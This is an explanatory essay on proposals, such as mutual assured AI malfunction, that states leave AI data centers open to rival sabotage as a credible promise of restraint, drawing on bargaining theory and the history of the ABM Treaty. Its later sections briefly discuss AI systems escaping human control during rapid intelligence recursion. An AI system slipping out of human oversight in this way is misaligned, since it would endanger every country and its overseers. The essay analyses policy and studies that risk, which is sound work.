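# Leaving AI Data Centers Open to Attack as a Commitment to Rivals

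## What it means to stay vulnerable as a promise

Leaving AI data centers open to attack is a proposed way for a state to make a promise of restraint believable. A state that expects a great advantage from artificial intelligence may want to assure its rivals that it will not use that advantage to dominate them, but the rivals have little reason to take its word. Under the proposal, the state keeps the data centers its AI depends on within reach of sabotage, so that a rival can stop a bid for dominance once one begins. Exposure here means vulnerability to a rival's attack that a state could reduce but deliberately keeps. Its opposite is hardening, which means burying, dispersing, defending or securing data centers and AI projects to make them harder to attack.

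The idea of staying vulnerable as a commitment to rivals comes from nuclear strategy. Its usual model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which left American and Soviet cities almost undefended against missiles. The idea has two main versions for AI. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which dates from 2025, is a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any project that bids for AI dominance. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), from 2026, is a treaty arrangement that places each side's new AI chips where the other can disable or destroy them. Opponents of both argue that protecting data centers would make peace more stable.

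### What a rival would attack

Compute is the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI, and the computing power those chips supply. Frontier data centers are the sites with the most compute, where developers train the most capable models. They need so much electricity and cooling that they are easy to spot.

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, although running it still takes compute. An attack that wrecks a data center may therefore leave the model intact if its owner has stored a copy elsewhere.

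Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. One possible route is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research and each generation builds the next. If that process ran quickly, a state with a modest lead could get far ahead before its rivals had time to catch up or negotiate.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, the two could divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why states fight anyway. The first is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent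 it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state does not believe its rival's promise because the rival will later have the power and the motive to break it.

In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, a rising state and a declining one bargain repeatedly over the same prize, and both know that the rising state's chance of winning a war will go up after the first round. To avoid war now, the rising state can offer its rival the whole prize in the first round and promise generous terms for later. But once it is stronger, it will do better by demanding the most that its rival would accept rather than fight, and no court or world government can hold it to its promise. The declining state can foresee this. If the expected loss of power is large compared with the cost of war, it does better to launch a preventive attack, fighting now to stop its rival from becoming stronger later.

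In this model, war can break out between two states that aren't greedy, understand each other perfectly, and would both like to avoid it. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but a single power in control of the Gulf's oil could have driven hard bargains for years. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That is one historian's reading of one continent, but it does suggest that real states have gone to war for this reason.

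How big must the shift in power be? Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a compact answer. Let fighting destroy a fraction d of the prize, let p be the rising state's present chance of winning, and let that chance go up by Δ. By fighting now, the declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of the prize. By waiting, it will later have to concede (p + Δ)(1 − d), which is what its rival could get by war, and can keep only the rest. When both states care enough about the future for the first round hardly to matter, fighting now is better if

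Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to cause an attack. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no rise is enough, since the rise, Δ, cannot exceed 1.

Speed matters as well as size. Powell's general condition compares the shift within a single period with the surplus that peace creates, so a rise that would cause war if it came all at once may pass peacefully when it is spread over many rounds, with concessions along the way. This is why intelligence recursion worries people who think in these terms. It is a way for a large shift to happen fast. The costs point in the same direction. A nuclear war might well destroy more than half of what the parties value, but sabotage of a data center destroys much less, and cheap attacks need only small shifts to justify them. (Powell's war is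 a fight to the finish, so his numbers do not carry over to sabotage, which settles less and might escalate.)

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war in that period, and attributes the risk more to commitment problems than to private information.

Fearon himself is more sceptical about how far AI could shift the balance. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even AI that matches or exceeds people across a general range of tasks would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a single strike. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and systems cut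 off from any network. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state has less to fear from a rival's lead than talk of dominance implies. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Both points seem correct, and together they make the size of the commitment problem depend on expectations about a technology that no one has yet seen in mature form.

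### Hostages and the power to make a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) had already considered how a person can make himself believed. He argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can get it for $16,000 if he first makes an enforceable bet, visible to the seller, that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. The seller can then check the buyer's incentives and doesn't need to trust his character.

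Promises need a similar device. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Schelling explains that it is a privilege because it gives a company the power to make a promise. Nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they had no way to hurt it when it defaulted.

States have no court in which to enforce their promises to each other, and Schelling considered what might take its place. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it unusable for military purposes. A kidnapper who would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police, faces a harder version of the problem. The victim might commit a crime in front of him, so that each could report the other. Ruining the island removes the ability to cheat, while the crime leaves the victim able to go to the police but with a reason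 not to. Leaving data centers open to attack works like the crime. The data centers keep running, and their owner can still start a race for dominance, but doing so puts them at risk.

Schelling (1980) took the idea further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In strategy, a hostage is something valuable that its owner leaves within a rival's reach and would lose by breaking a promise. Ancient rulers gave rivals their own children as hostages. Schelling imagined a modern equivalent in which every American five-year-old would attend kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. There would then be little chance of an American nuclear attack on Russia. He pointed out that a country can make hostages of its whole population without sending anyone abroad by giving up its defenses, because the other side can then do them as much harm at home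 as if it held them.

Schelling's book also describes a close forerunner of this problem. He wrote that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, "if there is any possible way to do so", because otherwise an enemy may attack in desperation while it still has a chance. The difficulty is finding a way to renounce such a weapon, and leaving data centers open to attack is an attempt to provide one.

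Staying vulnerable works as a promise by changing what the rival can expect from waiting. Fearon noticed that the declining state in his model has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to the stronger state's demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would not need to fight now. Exposed data centers make the later fight easier, so a rival that can still disable them next year gives up less by holding back this year. In Powell's terms, exposure shrinks Δ, the size of the shift in power.

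Schelling saw two weaknesses in hostages that also apply to data centers. First, their value is hard to prove. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her, and a government may care less about its data centers than it lets on. Second, exposing the wrong assets can make war more likely. Schelling thought mutual vulnerability was stable only when each side had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a rival's first attack. Exposed cities deter their owner from starting a war, but exposed missiles tempt the other side to fire first and their owner to use them before they are lost. Data centers are valuable property, as cities are, but they are also where the feared capability would come from, and military forces may come to depend on them. Much of the disagreement over exposure comes from whether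 writers see data centers as more like cities or more like missiles.

### Where exposure belongs among commitments

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders make their intentions believable. A leader ties hands by arranging to be punished later for not following through, typically by voters or other domestic audiences. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the start, for instance to mobilize troops. Sunk costs may show that a state cares about an issue, but they do not make the promise more painful to break, because the money is gone either way.

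Exposure is closer to tying hands than to sinking costs, since the main loss comes only if the state races and the rival responds. But the penalty comes from a foreign military or intelligence service instead of from voters. The state also bears some of the loss even if it keeps its word, because data centers left open to attack are vulnerable to false alarms, blackmail and attackers outside the bargain. Slantchev makes a similar point about military moves, which both sink costs and tie hands, so a theory that considers only one of these effects will misjudge them.

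A government that leaves its AI data centers open to attack can still change its mind at any time. Politicians may like this, since Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states in practice avoid tying their hands, even though theorists recommend it. The same freedom gives rivals a reason to keep watching, because the government could still decide to race or to start hardening its data centers.

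The threat that backs the promise can deter by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens costs beyond the failure. A rival that could only halt one training project would be relying on denial alone, while one that could also wreck the data centers behind a country's ordinary commercial AI would be adding punishment. The same terms apply to preventing attacks on AI projects, the subject of Mueller's chapter. He counts hardening and concealment as denial, because they make an attack likely to fail, and retaliation as punishment. He adds a third approach, reassurance and reward, which makes the status quo more attractive than an attack.

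### How likely must sabotage be?

A small calculation shows how much exposure has to achieve. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing. Take a state that must choose between restraint and a race for dominance. Let restraint be worth S to it, a successful race W, and a race that the rival disables F, with W the largest and F the smallest. Let q be the chance that the rival disables the race. Racing is then worth (1 − q)W + qF on average, and restraint is the better choice when

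q > (W − S)/(W − F).

If W is 100, S is 50 and F is 20, the threshold is 50/80, or 0.625, and the rival's chance of stopping the race must be higher than that to deter it. The low value of F assumes that the racing state would lose much more than the race, as it would if the attack also took down commercial data centers. If the state would lose only the project, F might be 45, barely worse than restraint. The threshold then rises to 0.91, so the threat of an attack that only stops the project deters the state only if the attack is close to certain to succeed.

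The prize matters at least as much. If W rises to 500 and F stays at 20, the threshold rises to about 0.94. This is a problem for exposure as a deterrent, since the governments that most need deterring are those that expect the most from winning. Better terms for restraint lower the threshold. With W back at 100, raising S to 70 brings it down to 0.375. A rival that offers trade or a share in the technology can therefore deter with a weaker threat.

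The chance q is the product of the chances that the rival detects the race, that it then decides to act, and that it then succeeds in disabling the project. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, q is about 0.65. That is just over the threshold of 0.625, so racing is worth about 48, compared with 50 for restraint. The margin is thin even though each chance looks high. If the chance of detection fell to 0.8, q would fall to 0.58 and racing would be worth more than restraint. When only the project is at stake, the threshold is 0.91, and each of the three chances would have to be about 0.97 to reach it.

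If the state hardens its data centers and the rival's chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.5, with the other two factors unchanged, q falls to 0.36 and racing is worth about 71. The state's promise of restraint is then no longer believable, even though it has not trained a new model or bought a chip. Later sections examine the three factors, beginning with the damage an attack would do.

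## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as the model

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which track incoming warheads by radar and fire interceptors to destroy them. The treaty lasted 30 years. Supporters of leaving AI data centers open to attack cite it as proof that rival great powers can choose to stay vulnerable.

### Why a shield could make war more likely

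A missile defense too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and 50 warheads would wreck either country. A surprise attack would destroy 920 of the victim's missiles and leave 80 for retaliation. Without defenses, those 80 warheads would ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks.

If each side then adds 100 interceptors that never miss, 900 warheads of a full attack still get through, but the interceptors stop all 80 warheads of the weakened retaliation. The side that strikes first can now destroy the other and escape unharmed. In a crisis, each side therefore has a reason to fire first, even if neither wants a war.

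If R missiles survive the first strike and the attacker's shield can stop I of them, R − I warheads reach the attacker. So a state that fears its rival's shield will try to raise R by building more missiles or hiding the ones it has. With 300 missiles on submarines that the attacker can't find, at least 200 warheads would get past a shield that can stop 100, and the first strike would be suicidal again.

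In late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy an ABM system called Nike-X. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson compared a light version, which would give 25 cities extra protection and cost $9.9 billion, with a heavy version, which would cover 50 cities and cost $19.4 billion. The table gives his projections, in millions, of American deaths in an all-out war in 1976.

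| | Soviets strike first, no Soviet buildup | US strikes first, no Soviet buildup | Soviets strike first, after buildup | US strikes first, after buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 80 | – | – |
| Light shield | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 |
| Heavy shield | 10 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

These shields are much better than the leaky one in the example. They save most Americans no matter who strikes first, and McNamara warned that real systems might do worse. He worried about how the Soviets would see the second column. A Soviet planner who relied on 80 million American deaths to deter an American first strike would see that number fall to 5 million. The Soviets would have to respond, and McNamara calculated that 650 extra mobile missiles would bring the number back up to 70 million. The United States would then have spent about $20 billion and be nearly where it started.

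The cost of the Soviet response depended on how much destruction Moscow thought it needed to threaten. If 22 million American deaths were enough to deter, the Soviets could restore that threat for a quarter of the shield's cost. At 44 million the two sides would pay the same, and at 66 million the Soviets would pay about $1.67 for every American dollar. By McNamara's own figures, the common claim that offense is cheaper than defense held only at the lower levels of destruction.

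The Joint Chiefs disagreed with McNamara in front of the president in December 1966. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction with confidence and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara answered that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react. He expected each side to spend $30 to $40 billion over two decades of competition and end up no better off.

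The best evidence for McNamara's view is how his own department behaved. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes how American planners in the 1960s prepared for a Soviet missile defense stronger than the highest intelligence estimates. The actual Soviet defense was rather poor, but it helped prompt them to buy missiles that could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target (MIRVs). The department had judged that being able to destroy 20 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter. By the end of the decade, its force could destroy half the population and 80 percent of industry.

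### Kosygin's objection

In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara argue for limits over lunch. Benjamin Read later summarized the exchange in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin said that the buildup of offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than ABMs did. He asked what mankind could gain by banning defenses while the buildup of offensive missiles continued. McNamara replied that he wanted limits on both, but Kosygin remained shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defenses.

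The setting may not have helped McNamara. In an August 1967 record from the National Security Archive (1967), a diplomat says it was a mistake to have him speak in front of so many people, and an American notes that the lunch broke up before McNamara had finished.

Kosygin had made his argument more fully in London that February, according to American notes from a British record in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He acknowledged that one side's defenses would stimulate the other to build more offensive weapons, but argued that nuclear war would be neutralized if every country could perfect its defenses. He also predicted that any money saved on ABMs would go into missiles.

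So Kosygin understood the logic. He objected to restricting missile defenses without also cutting the offensive weapons that made people want them, and later events partly supported his view. The two superpowers gave up national missile defense in 1972 and then added thousands of warheads over the following decade, mostly by fitting several to each missile.

In a September 1967 speech, McNamara warned that a heavy American missile shield would push the Soviets into a buildup, but then announced a smaller system to defend against China (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* treats the speech as a puzzle to be explained by bureaucratic and domestic politics.

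Soviet views also changed. By August 1970 the CIA had noticed that Moscow had scaled back its own ABM plans, probably because a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the system. On November 30, 1971, the Soviet delegation proposed an explicit ban on defending national territory. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, took this as evidence that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence, as Burr (2001) recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The proposal may also have been meant to head off American demands for detailed limits on radars, as Smith's delegation first thought.

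### What the treaty permitted

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) began with the Soviet idea, barring both sides from deploying an ABM defense of their territory or providing a base for one. As exceptions, each country could defend one area around its capital and another around a field of intercontinental missiles, each with a radius of 150 kilometers and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow and the Americans kept theirs near Grand Forks, North Dakota, with a right to switch locations once. Congress soon had the Grand Forks site closed.

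Much of the treaty concerns radars. A government might build interceptors in secret and install them fairly quickly, but the large radars that a national shield needs take years to build and are easy to see in satellite photographs. The treaty therefore allowed at most six radar complexes around a capital, each no more than three kilometers across, and at most two large radars and 18 smaller ones at a missile field. Any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where it could warn of an attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

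The limits on testing were also meant to prevent a quick breakout. Each side could keep up to 15 launchers at its test ranges. Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty also banned rapid reloading and launchers that fire several interceptors at once, and it barred both countries from giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. Both countries could modernize their systems within these limits.

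Each country checked the other by "national technical means", which in practice meant mostly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, discussed doubtful cases but could not punish either country. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and it had to explain what those events were.

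Under the treaty, each country could destroy the other's people and industry but not its means of retaliation. Missile defenses were allowed only at permitted sites, and even around Moscow, 100 interceptors would have made little difference against thousands of warheads. Retaliatory forces kept nearly all their protection, because governments could still bury missiles in hardened silos, keep bombers on alert and hide submarines at sea. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara had counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles below ground and 41 Polaris submarines, most of them hidden underwater at any time.

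That division is hard to copy for data centers, and critics charge that MAIM reverses it by exposing the contested capability itself. In addition, both superpowers already had a secure second strike in 1972, and the treaty helped preserve an existing standoff. Exposing AI data centers would have to restrain a state that may be about to pull far ahead, which is harder.

### Breaches and disputes

The United States discovered the most serious breach in 1983, when its satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory, so it broke the rule on early-warning radars. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty,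 and the Soviets dismantled it.

Verification had worked in that the Americans found the radar before it was operating, but it took six years and a change of leadership in Moscow for the Soviets to admit what it was. The United States could safely stay in the treaty throughout, and did, because one misplaced radar fell far short of a national missile defense and left plenty of time to respond. This example does not show whether anyone could verify the hardening of data centers in the same way.

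American conduct strained the treaty in a different way. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a missile shield that might include lasers and weapons in space. The treaty plainly banned developing and testing space-based ABM systems. But an agreed statement attached to it dealt separately with future systems "based on other physical principles", and in 1985 Reagan's lawyers argued that this allowed the United States to develop and test them. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, adopted this broad interpretation as official policy. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional one.

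The broad interpretation was odd because, as Burr's documents show, the Americans had themselves pressed to cover future technology in 1971, while the Soviets objected to "prohibiting something unknown". The American negotiator Raymond Garthoff had the words "currently consisting of" inserted before the list of ABM components so that the definition would not be limited to existing hardware. In January 1972 the Soviets accepted the American position, but asked to record it as an agreed interpretation instead of an article of the treaty. A decade later, American lawyers based their case for the broad interpretation on that separate document.

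The Soviet Union broke a clear rule by building a prohibited radar, while the United States tried to reinterpret a rule that had become inconvenient. Satellites could detect the radar but could not resolve a dispute over the treaty's wording.

### Withdrawal and what followed

By the 1990s American politicians worried less about Moscow than about a few missiles from North Korea, Iraq or Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026) describes how the American and Russian governments tried to adapt. In 1997 they signed agreements distinguishing regional defenses from strategic ones. In 1999 Congress voted by veto-proof majorities to deploy a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed, and President Bill Clinton proposed amending the treaty to permit 100 interceptors in Alaska.

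Russian analysts feared the effect shown in the numerical example above. Russia's missiles were aging, and a first strike that destroyed 80 to 90 percent of the silos might leave only 20 to 30 missiles to retaliate with. Alexander Pikayev calculated that 250 American interceptors would have a good chance of stopping them. His estimate shows why a small missile defense can alarm a country with a large arsenal, although it gives little weight to Russia's submarines and mobile launchers.

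President George W. Bush gave notice of the US withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia's first response was mild. It said that it did not feel threatened but called the withdrawal "a mistake", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). A day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, an arms reduction agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

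No immediate arms race followed the American withdrawal. The two countries agreed on further cuts in 2002 and again in the New START treaty of 2010. The American system was small, with 44 ground-based interceptors by 2017, and a full Russian retaliation would have overwhelmed it. The six months' notice mattered less than the time needed to build, since the first interceptors were not in place until 2004 and a real national shield was decades away. A rival that loses the protection of a treaty like this one gets most of its warning from seeing what the other side builds.

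Russian and Chinese objections to American missile defense grew as the technology improved. President Dmitry Medvedev warned in 2011 of a new arms race unless the two sides agreed on limits. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled new strategic weapons and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. China complained in 2016 about an American defense system in South Korea, and Chinese and Russian leaders issued joint objections in 2019 and 2022. It is hard to know how much of their buildups to attribute to missile defense, because a government that wants new weapons has an incentive to cite a foreign provocation.

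Sankaran still thinks the complaints have a basis. In policy documents from 2010 to 2022, the United States repeatedly said that its missile defenses were for rogue states and that it would rely on deterrence against Russia and China. Meanwhile it made its promise to stay vulnerable to those two countries hard to believe by spending more than $67 billion after 2001 on its main homeland system and developing better interceptors for ships. American officials had once ridiculed the Russian worry that these interceptors could stop intercontinental missiles, but in November 2020 an American destroyer used one to shoot down a target that imitated such a missile.

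The United States has since dropped much of the promise. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defense of the homeland against attacks by peer and near-peer adversaries as well as rogue states. The program, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had banned. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised a working system by the end of his term. Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilizing. New START expired on February 5, 2026, so no binding limit now applies to either missile defenses or offensive forces.

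The Small Wars Journal article argues that China's rise toward nuclear parity has made a two-sided arrangement inadequate. It proposes that the United States, Russia and China all deploy limited ground-based defenses, which would expand only as offensive forces shrink. This is close to what Kosygin wanted, and it raises the same problem, because one country would have to cut its missiles first while a rival builds interceptors.

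### Why Washington signed

An older account, outlined in Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), treats the treaty as a victory for strategic theory. According to that theory, preserving mutual vulnerability through arms control would bring crisis stability, in which neither side gains much by striking first, and arms-race stability, in which neither gains much by building more. Schelling helped develop these ideas, and Cameron notes elsewhere that the 1972 agreements fitted them well. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, made a similar argument in public when he told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting ABMs would reduce the incentive to deploy offensive weapons.

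In private Kissinger had argued almost the reverse. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviets' ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He suspected that the size of that retaliation would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. He thus saw Soviet vulnerability as an asset and American vulnerability as a handicap, the attitude that the treaty is supposed to have overcome.

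Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that domestic politics led Nixon to sign the treaty. Cameron writes that Nixon believed the United States needed a nuclear edge, but a sharp turn in public and congressional opinion in 1969 forced him to give up the missile shield. The documents that Burr collected fit this account well. In August 1969, Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tied Senate vote to save funding for Safeguard, Nixon's ABM program. By January 1971, White House staff thought Congress was highly unlikely to pay for a wider defense. They also estimated that the four planned sites would save only about 10 Minuteman missiles in the worst case.

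The negotiations were as muddled as the politics. In April 1970 the White House offered to limit each side to defending its capital, probably expecting the Soviets to refuse, which would help it get money from Congress. The Soviets liked the idea. Nixon then proposed four American sites and one Soviet site, which the Soviets found absurd. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted that he had no military rationale for the missile-field sites and said he couldn't understand how the United States had come to accept the capital-only plan.

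John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) puts more weight on competition, arguing that American leaders used the talks to steer the nuclear rivalry toward areas where the United States was stronger. Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) belongs to the same school and doubts that American leaders ever considered nuclear stalemate settled. A set of American briefing notes, *Special SALT Brief* (1972), supports them. The notes say that if the Soviet threat to American retaliatory forces grew too large, the United States could break out of the treaty, and that "nothing is lost" because it would gain time to develop a better defense for its missiles. They also say that MIRV, which the treaty did not limit, was the only offensive program the country had under way.

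The older account seems wrong about Nixon and Kissinger, but it fits the rest of the government better. Gerard Smith wanted to ban ABMs completely, and Nixon had to forbid Smith's delegation to propose it. Some of the opposition in Congress came from fear of an arms race, so McNamara's argument helped shape the treaty through the senators who refused to fund an ABM system. Maurer himself argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the treaty's supporters advanced disarmament, stability and advantage together over its lifetime.

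The dispute matters for AI because each account is a different explanation of what made the commitment strong. If the superpowers accepted vulnerability on principle, governments can learn to value being vulnerable, and their commitment to it will last as long as they believe in it. That could be a long time, but beliefs change with administrations, and by 2001 Bush's advisers considered the treaty outdated.

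Cameron argues that Soviet leaders had better evidence of American restraint than Nixon's word, because they could see that the Senate had nearly voted down his missile defense program. A rival today could look for similar evidence that a legislature won't pay to bury or defend data centers. But legislative opposition can fade, as it had by 1999, when Congress voted overwhelmingly for missile defense. A government that doesn't face open budget fights can't offer this kind of evidence.

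The competitive reading is the least encouraging. In 1972 each country gave up a missile shield that it could not yet have made work against the other. If that is why they signed, a state would leave its data centers exposed only until protecting them became practical, and some ways of hardening them already are. A state might also accept exposure in one area because it expects to win in another, as the United States did with MIRVs. Its rivals would then need to know what else it was building before its exposed data centers could reassure them.

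## The case for leaving AI projects open to sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The three argued that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that states should keep their AI projects open to sabotage so that the threat stays believable.

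The idea of threatening a rival's AI project predates MAIM. By 2022 people working on AI governance were asking what a state should do if a rival was likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could acquiesce, negotiate an agreement on how the rival would use the system, or threaten anything from sanctions to military strikes. An agreement looked like the least bad option because threats might escalate, but it was unclear whether either side could trust the other to keep it. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce a moratorium on AI development. MAIM added the suggestion that a state should leave its own projects open to sabotage by a rival.

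### Why rivals would want to stop the project

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out the dilemma behind the argument. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it can use the system against its rivals. If it loses control, the system may endanger every country, including the one that built it. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, so a government can want to stop it even if it doesn't believe AI could escape human control.

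A controlled superintelligence would be dangerous mainly because its owner could invent things so quickly. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a state with superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. They mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, but their argument doesn't depend on any one of these. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

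Hendrycks gave more specific examples in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, or help design a missile defense that works. Any of these could weaken a rival's secure second strike. Fearon's doubts about disarming a well-prepared nuclear power apply here, but Hendrycks answers that anyone who expects superintelligence to leave the balance intact is betting that no destabilizing inventions are left to find. That seems right in the long run, but it is less persuasive for the first year or two, when the leading state would still have to build and test its new weapons.

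To show how fast intelligence recursion might be, Hendrycks asked his listeners to imagine a company with about 200 researchers that acquires 100,000 world-class AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Its research workforce would grow to the equivalent of 10 million people, or 50,000 times its original size. Discoveries would speed up far less, because AI research depends on experiments, which need compute. But even a small part of that increase could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument in reply to the critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart.

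Recursion is also a likely point for people to lose control of AI, since human oversight would be minimal. Hendrycks notes that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think this could happen. The risk of an accident gives exposure an advantage over other kinds of commitment. Even if the United States could prove that it would never use superintelligence to dominate China, China would still have to worry that the Americans might lose control of it. The ability to disable the project would let China stop it if it became either reckless or aggressive.

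### Why sabotage looks easier than defense

Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large sites that give off a lot of heat. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most AI companies also have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. An attacker needs only one of these weaknesses, so a defender would have to fix them all.

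Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI data centers are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that removing all their weaknesses would take significant time and effort and severely hurt competitiveness. They don't estimate how much time or money it would take. Hendrycks makes a similar argument about secrecy in the interview. He thinks that protecting AI companies from a superpower's spies would take many years. He estimates that a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, and expects that a company would lose much of its workforce if it dismissed them or required security clearances for everyone.

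Time probably matters more than money here. A state that is six months ahead would end up 18 months behind if it stopped work for two years to bury its data centers. But it could keep training models at exposed sites while it builds a protected one, then move the work when the new site is ready.

The cost of hardening is also a weak deterrent when the prize is large. In the earlier example, a successful race is worth 100 to a state and a disabled project is worth 45. If hardening lowers the rival's chance of stopping the race from about 65 percent to 36 percent, it adds roughly 16 to the expected value of racing, so a state determined to race will harden unless that costs more than 16. If a successful race is worth 500, the threshold rises to about 131. MAIM depends on hardening being expensive compared with the prize, yet "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, describes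 the prize as something close to total power.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they recommend that governments preserve this position. The description and the recommendation need different evidence, and a reader can accept either without the other.

MAIM is an accurate description if governments can sabotage each other's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. There is fairly good evidence that they can, but less that they would. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea yet. He expected governments to reason their way to it once they took superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies routinely spy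 on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is plausible, but agencies prepare for many operations that political leaders never approve. MAIM is better understood as a forecast of how governments will behave than as a description of how they behave now.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments leave their data centers vulnerable to sabotage. They have to show that this is better than hardening them, because a leader could agree that the data centers are easy to sabotage today and conclude that fixing this is urgent. Their claim that defense is hard also weakens the case for the recommendation, because if defense is as hard as they say, nobody needs to ask states to refrain from it. An agreement not to harden data centers is useful only to the extent that hardening is feasible, and the more feasible it is, the less MAIM can depend on technology alone to keep them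 exposed.

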